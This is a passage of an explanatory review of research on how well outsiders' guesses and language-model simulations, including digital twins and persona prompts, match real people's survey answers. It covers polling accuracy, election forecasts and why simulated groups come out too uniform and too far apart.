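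Combining outsiders' guesses with direct answers from the target group worked best on a limited budget. Duan and colleagues' procedure estimates each outsider's bias, separately for toxic and harmless comments, and subtracts it from that person's guesses. It then adjusts the result for each comment using one to three direct answers from the target group, and estimates the biases again. Adding the direct answers almost always improved the estimates. When the budget was very large, using only direct answers was usually better.

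The cost ratios of five and ten to one were assumptions. Women and men are both easy to recruit, and the researchers paid more for estimating percentages on 24 comments ($1.60) than for labeling the same number directly ($1.20). Guessing saves money only if the target group is much harder to reach than the guessers, as speakers of a rare language or patients with a rare disease may be. But outsiders are less likely to know much about such groups, which could make their guesses more biased. Duan and colleagues advised against replacing direct answers with outsiders' guesses.

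### Predicting where two groups differ

A rater can estimate a group's percentage accurately without knowing anything about the group. Almost everyone objects to a violent threat, so a rater who predicts that 95% of women will find one toxic could be right just because she knows how people in general react. To test whether raters knew more than this, Amin and colleagues calculated the difference between two groups' true percentages for each comment and compared it with the difference between the raters' estimates for those groups.

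The real and estimated differences between women and men correlated at only 0.27 when raters estimated their own gender's views and at 0.35 when they estimated the other gender's, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. Raters estimating their own gender's views correctly identified which gender would object more on 65% of comments, compared with about 50% by chance.

Amin and colleagues also recruited 97 non-binary people. For differences between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31, higher than most of the language models achieved on the same task. For differences between women and non-binary people, it was only 0.08, but these two groups' reactions hardly differed, so there was little to predict.

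These correlations are low enough to matter to a developer deciding whether two groups need different chatbot replies. Raters who estimate both groups' overall reactions fairly well may still be poor at identifying which replies the groups disagree on.

### Images and emotions

Similar problems appear outside US politics and gender. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 raters from five ethnic groups to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than it did. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23.

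Most of these predictions were too high if "others" meant people like those in the study. No ethnic group's own ratings averaged above 1.09, but every group except White raters predicted a higher average for others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which seems to analyze the same ratings, reports that raters were asked how harmful "any other people" would find the image. Raters may have imagined the most vulnerable viewer instead of an average one. Some wrote that an image could distress survivors of sexual harassment or people who had lived through the September 11 attacks.

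Such answers could help a company find images that might hurt somebody, but they estimate poorly how most people would react. A question that named the group and asked for a percentage would avoid this ambiguity. These estimates of harm were too high, while Amin and colleagues found that people's estimates for toxic comments were too low, so a developer can't correct all predictions of harm by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that even when outsiders give only their own views, they overstate harm to some groups and understate it to others.

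*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could predict individuals' answers. It used 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed or chose "neutral". For each post, six other people then guessed the author's answers. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

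Guessers who shared the author's age, gender and race identified 29% of the emotions that the authors had reported expressing, averaged over the emotion categories, and other guessers identified 24%. Their F1 scores, which also penalize wrongly adding emotions and have a maximum of 1, were 0.32 and 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but small, and both groups missed most of the reported emotions.

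Weerasooriya, Duan, Li and their colleagues all recruited their raters in the United States. Men and women there live together, and supporters of the different parties see much of the same news, so raters guessing about another group had many chances to learn about it. An American rater guessing which reply would comfort a grieving Brazilian has probably had far fewer chances to learn about Brazilians.

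## How closely do language models match the answers of the people they imitate?

On a few questions that pollsters ask often, language models can estimate Americans' answers about as accurately as a survey of 1,000 people. On less familiar questions, their estimates can be off by ten points or more. They are also poor at predicting what a particular person will say, even with a long record of that person's earlier answers.

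Pollsters would like simulation to work because people have become hard to reach. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. The Pew Research Center has noted that some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people, and the polling company Gallup has begun researching the technology. Morris and colleagues wrote their study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and could lose business if simulated ones were just as good.

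### Methods of simulation

The simplest way to simulate a respondent is to put a demographic description in the prompt. To learn how Brazilians would like a chatbot to comfort them, a company could instruct a model to answer as a 45-year-old Catholic nurse from Recife, show it a faith-based reply and a secular one, and ask which she prefers. It would then repeat this with a thousand other descriptions that together match the Brazilian census, and count the answers.

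The company could also ask the model directly what percentage of Brazilians would prefer each reply. This is quicker and doesn't require census data, but it produces only the percentages the company asked for. With simulated individuals, the company could later compare other groups, for example nurses and teachers.

A digital twin needs much more data because it imitates one real person. The company would have to survey or interview each Brazilian at length, then put the record in the prompt before asking anything new. If the record is very long, software can pick out the earlier answers most relevant to the new question.

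Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains it on thousands of real survey answers, along with the questions and some facts about the respondents, to bring its predictions closer to real answers. The fine-tuned model can then imitate people from descriptions or serve as the basis for digital twins.

Early attempts at fine-tuning have been disappointing. Peng and colleagues tried to build twins on Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, and found its performance unsatisfactory. They thought this might be because Centaur was built on an older model, or because their questions differed from the ones it was trained on. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* also mentions difficulties the company had fine-tuning models on real responses.

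Morris and colleagues think fine-tuning on survey answers might still reduce errors. But they point out that for a question about a new event, the developer would first have to run the survey that the simulation was meant to replace. This is less of a problem for a company that wants to ask hundreds of related questions, because it could pay for one survey and use the answers many times.

### Described voters

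The best-known early study is *Out of One, Many* (2023) by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They turned the records of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, into short descriptions and had GPT-3 predict how each person had voted. The predictions matched the actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The overview *AI-generated survey data* notes that the predictions failed for independents, which suggests that the model relied heavily on party. Most Americans vote for their own party, so predictions based on party alone would probably have done well too.

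In 2025, Verasight began testing the method on its own respondents. It wrote descriptions of 1,500 of them, including their party, and had GPT-4o-mini predict their answers to three questions. The estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was only about four points off, but Morris reports in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

Even for Trump's approval, which the model estimated well overall, many individual predictions were wrong. The model predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. If 55% of respondents disapproved, these errors alone would have made his estimated approval rating 11 points too high, so errors in the opposite direction must have canceled much of the difference. Estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average.

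The third question, which pollsters rarely ask, was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes or leave the rules alone. The simulated respondents preferred the option that was less popular among real people, and almost none of them answered "don't know", though some real people did.

Verasight then added more information about each person, such as voting records and opinions on tariffs, and switched to a newer model. These changes improved some estimates and made others worse. In another test, Verasight simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other topics. The estimated share choosing each answer was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

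That error is large compared with the share of respondents who chose each answer. The 52 questions had 305 possible answers, or about six each, so the average answer drew only about 17% of respondents. The errors add up to about 85 points per question, but that total counts each misplaced respondent twice, once in the answer that is too low and once in the answer that is too high. The model therefore assigned about 43% of respondents to the wrong answer on an average question, not counting errors that canceled out.

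### A simulated poll built from real interviews

Morris and colleagues next tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they called THESEUS. They began with 1,000 anonymous census records of adult citizens and added facts about each person's local area. The census doesn't record political views, so they used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source. The model GPT-5.4 then gave the probability that each person would choose each answer, for example a 65% chance of approving of Trump, 30% of disapproving and 5% of not knowing. Finally, the researchers weighted the results to match the population.

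On 16 questions that the model had not been shown, the estimates differed from the real answers by an average of 6.6 points per answer. The table shows 11 of these questions. Its last column multiplies each error by the number of possible answers and divides by two, which gives the share of respondents that the estimate put under the wrong answer.

| Question | Possible answers | Average error per answer | Respondents in the wrong place |
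|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Iran operation a good use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Government health insurance for all | 5 | 6.5 points | 16% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
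| Voting for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Having heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

The top two results are about as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people, which typically misses a share near 50% by about 1.6 points. But many real polls already measure Trump's approval, so a simulated one adds little.

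Morris and colleagues give two reasons for these good results. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, and models train on them. Party, ideology and past vote also account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to both questions, so a model given these facts about a person has little left to predict.

The two reasons are hard to separate, because questions whose answers closely follow party lines also tend to be the ones pollsters ask most. The Iran and Venezuela questions both concern recent military action, but the model did much better on whether the Iran operation was worth the money than on whether people had heard about the Venezuela air strike. Opinions about a president's war probably follow party lines, while whether someone has heard about an air strike depends more on how closely they follow the news. A link to party may therefore help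 the model even when a topic is fairly new, though two questions are weak evidence.

The researchers had to put some of the uncertainty into the prompt themselves, telling the model to make "don't know" 18–35% likely on obscure policies but only 2–5% likely on Trump's approval. They could do this because they knew roughly how often Americans lack an opinion on such questions. A company that asks Brazilians about two chatbot replies might not know how often they lack an opinion.

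Having the model reason step by step about each person reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Asking the model for the national percentages directly and then moving the simulated answers halfway toward them also helped, especially on questions about recent events. Adding current news to the prompts mostly made the answers less accurate, because the simulated respondents all moved toward the national figures in the news summary.

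Simulating ten times as many people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. As with human guessers, more guesses remove random scatter but not the error they share. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made practically no difference either, so the two models probably make similar mistakes.

Simulated surveys can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and created 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), from their research center, reports their finding that simulated samples can become good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing human answers.

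THESEUS was less accurate for groups than for the whole public. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because it made each party look more evenly divided than it was. The 15,000 interviews it relied on would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel.

### Forecasting elections that had not happened

In most of these tests, the model's training data could have included similar poll results. To rule this out, Verasight used a version of THESEUS to forecast 14 US Senate races and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 election. It created 1,000 simulated people in each state, using data that matched the 2024 election results and the current balance between the parties. It then used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, to estimate their likely votes.

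| | Simulated polls | Averages of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error combines a lean shared by all the races with the scatter around it. Removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points of scatter for the simulated polls and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 for the real ones, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans. One possible reason is that Verasight matched its simulated people to the 2024 results, and some voters had changed their minds since.

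Fourteen races are too few to rank the methods with confidence, particularly as the methods differed by only one winner. The results also depend on preliminary vote counts. But this should have been a favorable test for simulation, because votes follow party lines more closely than most opinions do. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups whose votes are hardest to predict from party.

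### Twins with a long record

The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had much more information. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 whose prompt contained one American's answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Topics included personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and people took almost two and a half hours on average to answer the questions.

The researchers then ran 19 preregistered studies in which they asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions. The 164 outcomes included how willing someone was to share a certain article and how likely they were to apply for a certain job. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so the model could not have learned the results in training. The twins' answers correlated positively with their humans' answers on 157 of the outcomes, but the average correlation was only 0.20, as noted in the first section.

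The long records helped distinguish people from one another but did little to improve accuracy. On one measure of how little control people felt they had, the answers of twins given only 14 demographic facts had a correlation of 0.105 with their humans' answers, compared with 0.555 for twins given the full record. Accuracy, measured as in the first section, rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. People's answers were probably close together, so even a proxy that always guessed near the middle would have had high accuracy.

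The records also did not improve estimates of the average. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers' rough calculation is that averaging the answers of ten people would be about as accurate. A company that wants only a country's average rating of a reply would therefore gain little from building twins with long records.

The twins were more useful for predicting differences between individuals. A standard statistical model would have needed training data from about 180 people in each new study to match the twins' correlation. Giving the twins a short summary of each person's record worked about as well as giving them the full text.

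Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the digital twins, according to the Scimex press release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The twins captured too little of each person's individuality. They also tended toward stereotypes, for example answering as an average woman would instead of as the particular woman they represented. They were more accurate for people with high incomes and a lot of education. They were also more optimistic than people about human behavior and technology, and too rational.

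Some of these distortions matter more than others to a company that sells products. Twins that are too optimistic about technology would probably overestimate how much people will like a new AI product. Twins that are too rational might prefer the better-argued reply when the people they imitate would prefer the kinder one. Twins also lack individuality, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The next section covers the causes of this narrower spread.

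### Dutch respondents and their later answers

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested twins of people in the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. The researchers built the twins from answers given before 2023 and had them predict the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024.

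This cutoff applied to the twins' records, not to the models' training. All three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) are newer than the answers they had to predict, so they may have learned about Dutch opinion in 2023 from their training text, although they are unlikely to have seen individual panel members' answers.

The design shows how much each kind of information adds. The table gives GPT-5.4's results in predicting 500 people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires. The last column measures the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers to each question, where zero means they are identical.

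| Information in the prompt | Answers matched exactly | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar meaning instead | 53.1% | 0.306 |

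Giving a model detailed information about a person raised the share of exact matches by only about five percentage points. The predicted distribution of answers improved much more, and background facts such as age, income and household type accounted for more than two-thirds of that improvement. A researcher who wants a rough idea of how a population's answers are spread may therefore get most of the benefit from demographic descriptions, without collecting survey histories.

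The match rate may be low partly because people answer inconsistently, as in the study of couples by Scheibehenne and colleagues. However, people's answers about their religion or health are probably more consistent than their answers about unfamiliar dishes.

Jia and colleagues also sorted the real people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and did the same with the twins. The two groupings matched barely better than chance in nearly every version of the test. A market researcher who used twins to divide customers into types would therefore probably get the wrong types, even if the twins' answers to each question looked realistic.

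In the Dutch comparison, the twins did about equally well for men and women, different age groups and different kinds of household. The comparison did not divide people by education or income, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Peng and colleagues that twins do better for educated and rich people.

### Pew's comparison

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that regularly polls Americans, published a test of digital twins titled *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Aaron Smith and colleagues compared simulated surveys with high-quality opinion polls and concluded that the simulations estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

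Smith and colleagues report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. THESEUS, by contrast, made Democrats and Republicans look too similar. One difference between the methods is that THESEUS's model gave a probability for each answer, so a simulated Democrat could be 30% likely to disagree with the party.

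Like Verasight, Pew has a stake in surveys of real people, and it considers speaking to the public essential for measuring opinion. But its conclusion is unlikely to reflect only bias, because Peng and colleagues, who work mostly at a business school and see many uses for twins, also found that the twins fell well short of matching the people they imitated.

### The most favorable results

The most encouraging result for simulations of individual people comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who used interview transcripts to simulate 1,052 Americans. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own earlier answers. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers when asked again, the simulations would have matched 68%.

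Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because a proxy can't be expected to predict answers that people don't repeat, but it can also make weak predictions look strong. In the study by Peng and colleagues, participants' agreement with their own earlier answers, measured on other questions, was 0.817. Dividing the accuracies in the first section by that figure gives 92% for the twins, 90% for the same model without any information about the person and 77% for random answers. Park's figure is not directly comparable, because the questions were different, but it also needs a baseline to show how much the interviews contributed.

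The General Social Survey is also well known, so its results may have been in the model's training data. *AI-generated survey data* reports that the interviews gave no advantage in economic games, where people decide how to divide or invest money. Still, interviews can capture a person's experiences and reasons in a way multiple-choice answers can't, so it makes sense for a company that needs to imitate individuals to try them.

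Models have also done well at predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature* in 2026. According to Ben Recht's *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt reported in October 2026 that models predicted the outcomes of randomized trials published that year with surprising accuracy.

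Recht, who is skeptical of simulated respondents, calls language models excellent at prediction but doubts that they can measure opinion. An election result or the outcome of a trial is a definite number that a forecaster can get right without talking to anyone. Public opinion on zoning is much vaguer, and even a real survey's results depend partly on the wording and on who agrees to take part. Some of the errors in these studies may therefore come from the human surveys used as the standard.

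The success with experiments is less useful to someone who needs to know how many people hold a view, because an experiment measures the difference that a change makes, such as whether adding a line about faith makes a reply more popular. A model could predict that difference correctly while overestimating the popularity of both versions by 15 points, like the shifted proxy in the first section. Models can also get differences wrong. In an earlier test, the twins built from 500 answers reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the researchers looked for.

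### Which questions models answer well

Results for politics and personality differ between the studies. Jia and colleagues found that digital twins of Dutch people came closest to the real distribution of answers in areas that included politics and values, family and household, and religion and ethnicity. Personality was one of their weakest areas. The American twins in the study by Peng and colleagues did worse in politics and better on social matters and personality.

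Peng and colleagues looked mainly at individuals' answers, while the Dutch ranking concerns distributions. But the subject of a question also seems to matter less than how people arrive at their answer. THESEUS estimated the vote for Congress to within two points but missed by 11 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, though both questions are political. A person's vote usually follows from their party, while many people have never thought about the trade-off and have to work out an answer on the spot.

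Models do best when the prompt contains a stable fact about the person that the answer follows from, and when pollsters have often asked the question. They also do better when there are few possible answers and most people agree. In the Dutch study, the easiest to predict were questions whose answers varied little and people with common patterns of answers, but a proxy that always gave the most common answer would do well on those too.

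Language models do worst on questions about recent events, trade-offs that few people have considered, and personal experience or taste. They also do badly at predicting unusual people and rare answers. Verasight excluded multiple-answer questions from its main analysis of the 52-question test because the results on them were so poor.

A grieving user's preference between a faith-based and a secular reply resembles both kinds of question. Religion is a stable fact about a person, so a woman in São Paulo's weekly church attendance is a useful clue for a model. But the choice is also a matter of taste, opinions within Brazil are divided, and pollsters don't routinely ask about it. Apart from the Dutch one, the tests described here were nearly all on Americans, so they give a developer little reason to trust a model's estimate for Brazil without asking some Brazilians first.

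## Why do simulated groups come out too uniform and too far apart?

Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60% of party A and 40% of party B support a policy. A company simulates both parties with a language model, and 95% of the simulated members of party A support the policy, compared with 5% of those in party B.

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the parties | 20 points | 90 points |
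| Chance that two members of the same party disagree | 48% | 10% |
| Share of the variation in answers that party explains | 4% | 81% |

The simulated overall figure is exactly right, so a company that checked only the national average would miss the errors. But the simulated gap between the parties is more than four times the real one, and disagreement within each party has nearly disappeared. The share in the last row ranges from 0%, when knowing someone's party doesn't help predict their answer, to 100%, when it predicts their answer perfectly. For two equal groups with 50% support overall, this share is the square of the gap (0.2² = 0.04 and 0.9² = 0.81).

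Tests of real models show a similar loss of disagreement. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares simulated and real answers to a question about abortion from many subgroups of Americans. In 40% of the real subgroups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer. When GPT-4 and a large Llama model simulated the answers, this was true of 80% of subgroups. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to 27 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, had only about 24% of the real standard deviation. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

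### Choosing the most likely answer

Part of the problem would arise even if a model's percentages for each group were accurate. If 60% of party A and 40% of party B support a policy, a model that gives every member their party's most common answer will show 100% support in party A and 0% in party B. The gap is exaggerated because the parties' majorities are on opposite sides. If real support were 80% and 60%, both parties would come out at 100%, which is too uniform but leaves no gap between them.

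As the first section showed, guessing the most common answer every time predicts individuals better than guessing in the true proportions. Any method that aims at individual accuracy will therefore tend to lose variety, whether or not it uses a language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, kept 72% of the real variance in survey answers, while language models kept 67% to 85%.

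### Too much weight on demographics

Models produce large differences between groups that hardly differ, which the random forest result can't explain. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real people from the US General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

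Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, while simulated people differed by 74. This is an extreme case, but in the median comparison, demographics still explained roughly 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps between models and people, because each model answered for only about 100 people per question, and small samples can make groups look different when they aren't.

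Even so, the errors would mislead a company choosing which customers to target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the median gap between groups 2.3 times too large on the American questions and 2.5 times too large on the international ones. It picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Larger models were no better, and Sonnet generally exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

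Chen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions of individuals' answers with a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model was more accurate than the table on the American questions, and the table was 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate on the international ones.

Demographics are often weak predictors of an individual's judgments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how 5,002 raters would label comments for toxicity. Adding the raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and grouping raters at random worked about as well. The models had already learned from each rater's earlier labels, so demographics might help more when nothing else is known about a rater. The ecological fallacy is the mistake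 of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether a demographic description helps models predict a person's survey answers. They had two small models answer more than 70,000 pairs of an American respondent and a World Values Survey question, with and without a description of the respondent that covered up to eight attributes, including age, income, religion and ethnicity.

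| | Matches without a description | Matches with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing would have matched 27.3%. The largest changes tended to be in small groups. Among people who had never had a job, the description lowered Llama's matches from 39.2% to 30.6%, but among 15 Orthodox Christians it raised Qwen's from 32.8% to 37.1%. With so few people, some of these changes are probably due to chance. The abstract describes the harm more strongly than these results justify. Neither model is close to the current state of the art. Still, a company can't assume that describing Brazilian users in a prompt will bring a model's answers closer to theirs.

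### Descriptions written by outsiders

A model may also learn about a group from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that online text rarely identifies its author's demographic group. When a text mentions blind people, for instance, a sighted person may well have written it, so a model that answers "as a blind person" may draw on what sighted people write about blind people.

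Researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether four language models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the imitations.

When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect in tasks such as judging whether a comment was toxic, because identity made little difference to how people or models answered.

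If labels cause the problem, it should shrink when the prompt uses a cue that comes from group members themselves, such as a name, since authors often sign what they write. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. Names had less effect for white people. The models in this study date from 2023, so the result is better evidence that labels cause the problem than of how large the problem is today.

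Wang and colleagues also blame the loss of variety on cross-entropy, the penalty that models minimize when they learn to predict text. They argue that it rewards the most likely output. But cross-entropy also penalizes exaggeration. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that gives support a probability q has an average penalty of

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q))

If 60% of a population prefers an option and a model gives that option probability q, the model's expected log loss is 0.67 for q = 0.6 and 1.23 for q = 0.95. Training only to minimize this loss therefore favors learning the true mix. Later experiments suggest that much of the variety disappears at a later stage of training.

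### Training after pretraining

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with examples of good replies and continues with preference data or other rewards. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through these stages, using World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. Spread here is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones.

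| Stage | Exact matches | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preference data | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained version, also trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The base model's answers were somewhat too varied, and the first stage of post-training cut their spread in half while hardly improving accuracy. Training on real survey answers improved accuracy but narrowed the spread further. The survey-trained model kept 70% to 87% of the real spread in rich Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Always giving each country's most common answer would have matched 63.2% of the answers with no spread, so the survey training seems to have moved the model toward that strategy.

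Models lose variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two model lines that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety while learning from example replies, and the other while learning from preference data. Removing a model's safety training doesn't reliably restore variety, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*.

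Post-training also seems to widen the gaps between simulated groups. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, simulating groups such as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained versions. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are more accurate on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models are more accurate where people agree.

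Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Democrat, and that this single character narrows the answers. They acknowledge that post-training might simply make outputs less varied. Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether the same contrast holds for those models.

### Following the party line on every issue

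A simulation can get each party's support for every policy right and still create unrealistic people. Suppose 60% of the members of an invented party A support each of five unrelated policies, and members decide on each one separately. About 8% of them would then support all five (0.6⁵). If support for each policy were 95%, about 77% would support all five.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are found mainly among people who follow politics closely. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found much more consistency in simulated publics. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents from three American surveys. In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate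 policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme, with less than half the real spread of opinion within each party.

### Why randomness makes answers unstable

Making the answers more random did not fix their uniformity in two studies. Both raised the temperature, a setting that makes less likely outputs more common. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in the survey-trained Llama model, but only 3.7% of the answers changed and their spread barely moved. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until it wrote nonsense, and its answers still had less variety in meaning than people's.

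Even when randomness produces the right mix of answers, it does so by making each simulated person inconsistent. Suppose every simulated member of party A has a 60% chance of supporting a policy. The party will split about 60–40, as it should, but if the company asks the same simulated people again, only 52% will give the same answer. Real people are much more consistent, because a 60–40 split among them mostly reflects lasting differences between people.

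Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with 253 real respondents who answered the same questions again after ten days. The real respondents switched to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, simulated people switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under the usual methods of adding variety, which included higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions not to follow the party line. A company that ran such a simulation twice might wrongly conclude that an advertising campaign had changed many minds.

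### Giving personas lasting differences

Their alternative gives each simulated person some lasting traits in addition to the demographic profile:

- **Political engagement.** 25% of personas follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do.
- **Values.** Each of six values, such as tradition or personal success, is randomly "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the person.
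- **Departures from the party.** On a given issue, a persona may be more liberal or more conservative than most people with the same politics. Highly engaged personas never depart from the party line, moderately engaged ones do so on about half of issues, and the least engaged do so on about four-fifths.

One persona in the study is a liberal, strongly Democratic white man in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than most people like him on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

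The researchers then make each persona answer more consistently by raising the probability of every answer to a power of about 6.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, if a persona has a 60% chance of giving one answer and a 40% chance of giving another, the chances become 94% and 6%. On its own, this step would recreate the problem in the invented example, because every member of a party would give nearly the same answer. It avoids that problem here because the personas' traits make them favor different answers. The researchers then adjust the answers to match each party's percentages in a real survey.

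The table shows Qwen's results on one of the surveys, after the same adjustment for every method. The first column of figures measures how far the correlations between answers are from those among real people. The second measures how consistent repeated answers are, relative to people's.

| | Error in correlations | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographics only | 1.65 | 0.52 |
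| Demographics with a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Instruction not to follow the party line | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| The same instruction, with answers made consistent | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Lasting traits | 1.68 | 0.95 |

Lasting traits do no better than a higher temperature when the only measure is correlations. But a higher temperature makes answers more random, which weakens every correlation, including those that were too strong, so it can improve this score without making the simulated people more realistic. When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, lasting traits had the smallest error in all six combinations of two models and three surveys, though in one combination the lead could easily be due to chance.

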